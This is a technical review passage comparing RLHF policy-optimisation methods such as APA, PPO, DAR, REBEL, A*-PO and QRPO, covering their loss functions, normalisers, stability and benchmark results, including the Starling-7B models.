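PPO was the weakest of the four in both cases. It still beat DPO on fixed data, which scored 75.5 with the first model, as Ivison and colleagues also found. Like Zhu and colleagues, He and colleagues were promoting their own method, and their PPO runs may also have had room for improvement. Still, PPO's poor results in a second codebase, with newer models, make it less likely that the 2023 result was due only to trlX's default settings. Neither study included APA, so neither can confirm the size of its lead.

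### Sample efficiency

The claim that APA gains more reward from the same number of responses is the best supported of the three. It held across three datasets and several model families. In the StackExchange runs, it also held at a similar KL divergence.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge from the PPO ablation that PPO without its KL penalty can be as sample-efficient as APA, so PPO is not inherently slow to learn. It is fairer to say that APA gained more reward for a given amount of movement away from the initial policy. Even that is uncertain at 6 billion parameters on the HH data, because APA had both higher reward and higher KL. appliedAI considered APA unambiguously better only for the smaller models, and noticed that APA's distance from the initial policy seemed to grow with model size.

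Settling the matter would require running each method at many KL coefficients and plotting reward against KL. He et al. did this for DAR, PPO and other methods in 2026, but their KL values for DAR and PPO are not directly comparable. For DAR they plotted a mixture of the KL to the initial model and the KL to the current one, and for PPO they plotted a different quantity. For APA, the 2023 ablation tested only two values of λ on one small model.

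The HH runs were also short, using at most about 80,000 responses each by the estimate above. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found that PPO kept closing the gap to the best achievable reward well after 2 million responses. Their task was different, but the comparison is a reason to read APA's lead as faster early progress that may not last.

### Stability

With three seeds, APA avoided the sudden drops that occurred with PPO in the small HH models. The evidence for what caused these drops is weaker. Zhu and colleagues blame the KL controller in their conclusion, but they also report instability in PPO without it. Clipping, the value network and the learning rate remain possible causes.

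How much PPO's results vary between seeds depends partly on the setup. In the experiments by He and colleagues, its summarisation win rate had a margin of ±0.9 points across seeds with the first Qwen model and ±5.8 with the second. RLOO and GRPO had margins below 2 points with the second model. When they added KL penalties towards both the initial and the current model to PPO, its results still varied more between seeds than DAR's. They attribute this to PPO's reliance on accurate value predictions, and APA also relies on a value network.

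He and colleagues also tested whether regression itself brings stability. When they optimised DAR's objective directly by policy gradient, the reward collapsed during training, while the regression version stayed stable. DAR's stability is not evidence that APA is stable, even though APA is also a regression, because DAR's weights are always positive and capped, while APA's errors can have either sign and have no cap. At the start of a round, APA's average gradient is the gradient of the KL-regularised objective F, which has the same form as the direct version that collapsed: an advantage minus a multiple of the log ratio to an anchor. But the two use different anchors, and one works on tokens and the other on whole responses, so the collapse does not imply that APA will collapse too.

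PPO's other alleged fault was mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's output. The APA experiments tracked it only indirectly, through the KL divergence from the initial model, which is a reasonable check for extreme collapse. If a model always gave the same 100-token response, and the initial model assigned each of those tokens a probability of 0.5, the KL over the whole response would be 69 nats. A low KL rules out such a collapse but not smaller losses of variety.

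### Fewer settings

APA has fewer settings than the PPO implementation in the experiments because it drops the clipping ranges and the KL controller. It keeps the GAE weight, the weight on the value network's loss, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over each batch.

It is uncertain how much work this saves. APA still has the KL coefficient, λ, which Ivison and colleagues found important to tune in PPO. In the 2023 experiments, a good value of λ differed by a factor of ten between the Pythia models and Dolly on the same dataset. In the one ablation where Zhu and colleagues varied λ, reward and KL moved as expected. A constant coefficient is easier to understand than a controller that changes it during training, but PPO can use a constant coefficient too. PPO also does not need the clipping range for the ratio when it takes one gradient step per batch, so APA is only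 slightly simpler for users who train that way.

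## Who used APA, and how later squared-error methods differ

The best-known model trained with APA is Starling-LM-7B-alpha, a chat model that a Berkeley team released in November 2023. Two of its five developers, Banghua Zhu and Jiantao Jiao, had also worked on APA.

### Starling-7B

In *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues used APA to train OpenChat 3.5, an open chat model built on Mistral-7B. The reward came from a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on Nectar, a dataset of prompts and responses ranked by GPT-4. They call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback because GPT-4 replaced the human labelers.

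| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 7.81 | 88.51 | 64.3 |
| Starling-LM-7B-alpha | 8.09 | 91.99 | 63.9 |

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores a model's answers out of 10. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of responses that a judge model prefers to those of a reference model, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Starling scored just above Claude 2's 8.06 on MT-Bench, behind only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. On MMLU, Claude 2 scored 78.5, almost 15 points more than Starling. GPT-4 both ranked the training data and judged MT-Bench, so some of the gain may come from learning to give answers that GPT-4 rates highly. Starling's score fell slightly on MMLU, which doesn't use a judge.

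It is unknown how much of the gain is due to APA. Zhu, Frick and colleagues report no PPO run with the same data and reward model, and they don't give the KL coefficient or other training settings. The table compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, and another algorithm might have done as well with the same reward.

The successor, *Starling-LM-7B-beta*, was released in March 2024 by Zhu, Frick and colleagues, a larger team at the company Nexusflow. They trained it with PPO instead of APA, and it scored 8.12 on MT-Bench, 0.03 higher than its predecessor. The model card doesn't explain the switch. The team also used a newer version of OpenChat 3.5 and a 34-billion-parameter reward model, so the two scores can't be used to compare the algorithms.

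### Code, publication and Pairwise PPO

The APA code is on GitHub under the MIT licence, and appliedAI praised it as a useful starting point for other RLHF algorithms. It builds on CarperAI's trlX (*Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*), but trlX did not adopt the method and lists only PPO and ILQL as its algorithms. APA is easy to add to a PPO codebase because its loss needs only the advantages and the log probabilities under the initial model.

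The Hugging Face page for the paper by Zhu and colleagues lists 20 models that cite it. That probably overstates how many people trained with APA, because copies of Starling-LM-7B-alpha can carry the same citation. Starling's page lists 19 merges with other models and 17 compressed versions.

The APA paper appears to have remained a preprint, since neither its November 2023 revision nor Microsoft's publication page for it lists a journal or conference.

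Later in 2023, Zhu and Jiao worked with Tianhao Wu and others on another algorithm, Pairwise PPO. It samples two responses y and y′ to the same prompt and follows the gradient

½ · (R(y) − R(y′)) · ∇( log π_θ(y | x) − log π_θ(y′ | x) )

with clipping as in PPO. The motivation is that human comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, and the subtraction removes that constant. Pairwise PPO is a policy gradient method and has no squared error, but the same subtraction can also remove Z.

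### Cancelling Z with a second response

Most later squared-error methods treat a whole response as a single action. For a prompt x, the target policy then satisfies

log( π*(y | x) / π_anchor(y | x) ) = R(x, y)/λ − log Z(x)

where the anchor is π_init or π_old, and Z(x) is the average of exp(R/λ) over responses from the anchor. The formulas below write λ for the KL coefficient throughout, whatever symbol the original papers use. One way to deal with log Z(x) is to drop it, as APA does with its own normaliser. Zhang points out that GPO, a method that learns from preference scores, does this too. The papers on three of the methods below, A*-PO, QRPO and DAR, do not cite APA, so their resemblance to it is no evidence of influence.

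REBEL, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares two responses to the same prompt. Its loss is

( log(π_θ(y | x)/π_old(y | x)) − log(π_θ(y′ | x)/π_old(y′ | x)) − (R(x, y) − R(x, y′))/λ )²

Both responses have the same log Z(x), so it cancels from the difference without approximation. DPO relies on the same cancellation, but it fits preference labels, while REBEL fits differences in reward.

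APA could not easily use this trick, because a batch normally contains the advantage of only one token after any given text. Using pairs also has a drawback for whole responses, which *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* describes. When both responses are better than what the model currently writes, training on their difference can lower the probability of the weaker one, even though the model should produce it more often.

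### Estimating Z before training

A*-PO needs only one response per prompt during training, because it estimates Z(x) beforehand. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, sample eight responses to each prompt from the initial model and compute

V̂(x) = λ log( average of exp(R/λ) over the eight responses )

which estimates λ log Z(x). They then minimise

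( λ log(π_θ(y | x)/π_init(y | x)) − (R(x, y) − V̂(x)) )²

on fresh responses from the current model. Like APA, this method has a fixed anchor and no clipping. Unlike APA, it has no value network.

Brantley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Several of them had also worked on REBEL, which they included in the comparison. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

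| Method | Accuracy on MATH500 (%) | Training time (hours) | KL from initial model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 74.4 | 20.5 | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 73.2 | 20.2 | 0.172 |
| REBEL | 74.6 | 14.7 | 0.124 |
| A*-PO | 76.2 | 11.0 | 0.078 |

The evidence that A*-PO saves time is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. MATH500 has 500 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, and with the two smaller models A*-PO was either as accurate as the other methods or slightly less accurate than the best. It was the fastest method and stayed closest to the initial model at all three sizes.

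The normaliser in these runs was also incorrect. Brantley and colleagues set λ to 0.5 when estimating V̂ and to 0.001 in the loss. If the initial model solves a problem a quarter of the time, the exact value of λ log Z is 0.48 at λ = 0.5 and 0.999 at λ = 0.001. With 0.48 in the loss, the target log probability of a correct answer is about 520 higher than the initial one, which is impossible, like the probability of 1.36 in the three-token example for APA.

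A*-PO probably works despite this error for the same reason that APA works with Z = 1, which is that the responses come from the current model and each batch provides only two updates. The error still adds noise, which would explain why the reward rose as Brantley and colleagues used more samples to compute V̂, and why accuracy levelled off at about eight samples.

Another option is to learn log Z(x) during training. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* describes DRO, a 2024 method that uses the same squared error but trains a value function alongside the policy to supply this term. DRO therefore requires training a second model, as APA does with its value network.

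### Choosing a reward that makes Z known

Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO) changes the reward so that Z has an exact formula. The new reward R_q is the fraction of the initial model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than the response in question. If the original reward is continuous, R_q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for responses from the initial model, whatever the reward model or prompt. The average of exp(R_q/λ) is then an easy integral:

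Z = λ(exp(1/λ) − 1)

and the loss is

( R_q(x, y) − λ log Z − λ log(π_θ(y | x)/π_init(y | x)) )²

At λ = 0.1, λ log Z is 0.77, so the target raises a response's probability only if that response beats about 77 per cent of the initial model's responses. APA's target raises the probability whenever the advantage is positive.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* also calculates that a usable direct estimate of Z would need about 10⁴⁰ samples if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and λ is 0.1. A*-PO can use only eight because its rewards are 0 or 1 and its λ for the estimate is 0.5, so exp(R/λ) is either 1 or about 7.4. Estimating Z directly is therefore practical for right-or-wrong rewards with a large λ, but infeasible for an unbounded reward model with a small λ.

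Because its Z is exact, QRPO can learn from a fixed dataset, which APA failed to do. On LeetCode programming problems, QRPO raised the average share of test cases passed by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 20.9 to 32.7 per cent, compared with 30.2 for DPO and 26.1 for REBEL. Its lead in chat was smaller. The same Llama model's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 50.6 per cent, against 49.2 for the next best method, and with a Mistral model the lead was 0.4 points or less. Each method had the same budget of 225 trained models, so this comparison is fairer than most in this literature.

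The quantile does not measure how much better one response is than another. It also becomes uninformative once the trained model beats nearly everything the initial model can write, and the QRPO paper suggests updating the reference model when that happens. Estimating the quantile precisely seems to matter less, since the best chat models used only one or three reference responses per prompt, and with one response the estimate can only be 0 or 1.

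### Replacing log Z with the mean reward

The Kimi team, which trained the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models, used a loss that is closer to APA's. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, write it as

( log(π_θ(y | x)/π_old(y | x)) − (R(x, y) − R̄(x))/λ )²

where R̄(x) is the average reward of π_old on that prompt, which the method estimates from several responses. The difference R − R̄ is the advantage of the whole response. Apart from scale, this is the APA loss with responses in place of tokens and π_old in place of π_init. Using R̄ for λ log Z is the same approximation as setting APA's Z to 1, because APA's Z contains advantages, from which the mean is already gone.

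Xu and colleagues worked out what this loss optimises when λ is small and the approximation is poor. With unlimited data and a flexible model, its minimiser is the policy π that maximises

(average of R over π) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_old) − c · χ²(π ‖ π_old)

Here χ² is the average of (π/π_old − 1)² over responses from π_old. It penalizes large increases in probability more heavily than KL does. The coefficient c depends on the rewards. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a fraction p of responses is correct, c approaches p(1 − p)/2 as λ goes to zero, so some restraint remains even when λ provides almost none.

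With p = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, for example, the exact target would cut wrong answers to about one fifty-millionth of their previous probability, giving a success rate of almost 100 per cent. The ideal solution of the mean-reward loss leaves them at about 11 per cent of their previous probability, giving a success rate of 90 per cent.

The result of Xu and colleagues also covers the first round of APA, when π_old is still π_init. Applied token by token, it gives the same 0.83 as the earlier three-token example. They also give a practical argument for the approximation. When λ is small, an estimate of log Z from a few responses is unstable, so the exact method can fit a badly wrong target, while the mean reward is much steadier. In their mathematics experiments, the mean-reward loss performed better than GRPO. Their argument supports dropping the normaliser better than the small-advantage argument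 in the APA paper does, because it holds where the approximation is inaccurate.

The Kimi loss does not keep the model close to π_init because its reference policy changes every round. This matters less in mathematics, where the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct and is harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

### A possible repair for APA

Zhang works with tokens and advantages, as APA does, and obtains the missing constant almost for free. The method, KL-regularized policy optimization (KLPO), allows any constant in the squared error at each state and picks the one that makes the average error smallest. Since advantages average to zero under π_old, that constant is a KL divergence, and the loss becomes

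( log(π_θ(a | s)/π_old(a | s)) − Adv(s, a)/λ + KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) )²

Computing the KL term requires the next-token probabilities of two models, but not the advantages of tokens the model did not generate. When π_θ reaches the target, the term equals log Z(s).

KLPO is anchored at π_old, but the same derivation works for APA's anchor. The constant to add inside APA's square is then

KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) − KL(π_old ‖ π_init)

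With exact advantages and a flexible enough model, the repair would make π* the minimiser, as Theorem 1 in the APA paper states it already is. It adds the work of handling a full distribution over the vocabulary at every token, but Zhang shows that a few random draws can instead give an unbiased estimate of the KL term in KLPO. It is unclear whether the repair would improve APA in practice, because the wrong Z matters little when each round changes the model only slightly.

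### Blending the two anchors

DAR avoids the problem of Z because it is a weighted regression, like AWR. The extra factor that He and colleagues put into AWR's weights changes the anchor. The target becomes proportional to

π_init(y | x)^α · π_old(y | x)^(1−α) · exp(Adv(x, y)/λ)

At α = 0 this is AWR's target, and at α = 1 the anchor is the same as APA's.

In the earlier example of a constant advantage over ten rounds, AWR's log ratio to the initial model reaches 1.0 and APA's stays at 0.1. With α = 0.1, a value He and colleagues used in their ablations, DAR's log ratio reaches 0.65 after ten rounds and cannot exceed 1.0. Even a small α therefore limits drift from the initial model, while allowing much more of it than APA would at the same λ.

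He and colleagues also tested DAR with a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. DAR raised the MT-Bench score of Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 8.33 to 8.54, while GRPO raised it to 8.43 and RLOO to 8.41.

An earlier version of the work gives reason for caution about DAR's large lead over PPO. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, PPO's win rate against the starting model was 65.9 per cent on summarisation and 72.9 on helpfulness. In the 2026 paper, the figures for what appears to be the same setup are 72.9 and 80.6, while DAR's results hardly changed. A PPO baseline can evidently move by seven points or more between two sets of runs by the same group. The 2025 version also tested a much simpler method, supervised fine-tuning on the best of several sampled responses, which reached 98.1 per cent on summarisation. This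 nearly matched DAR's 98.3, although the summaries were over 60 per cent longer.
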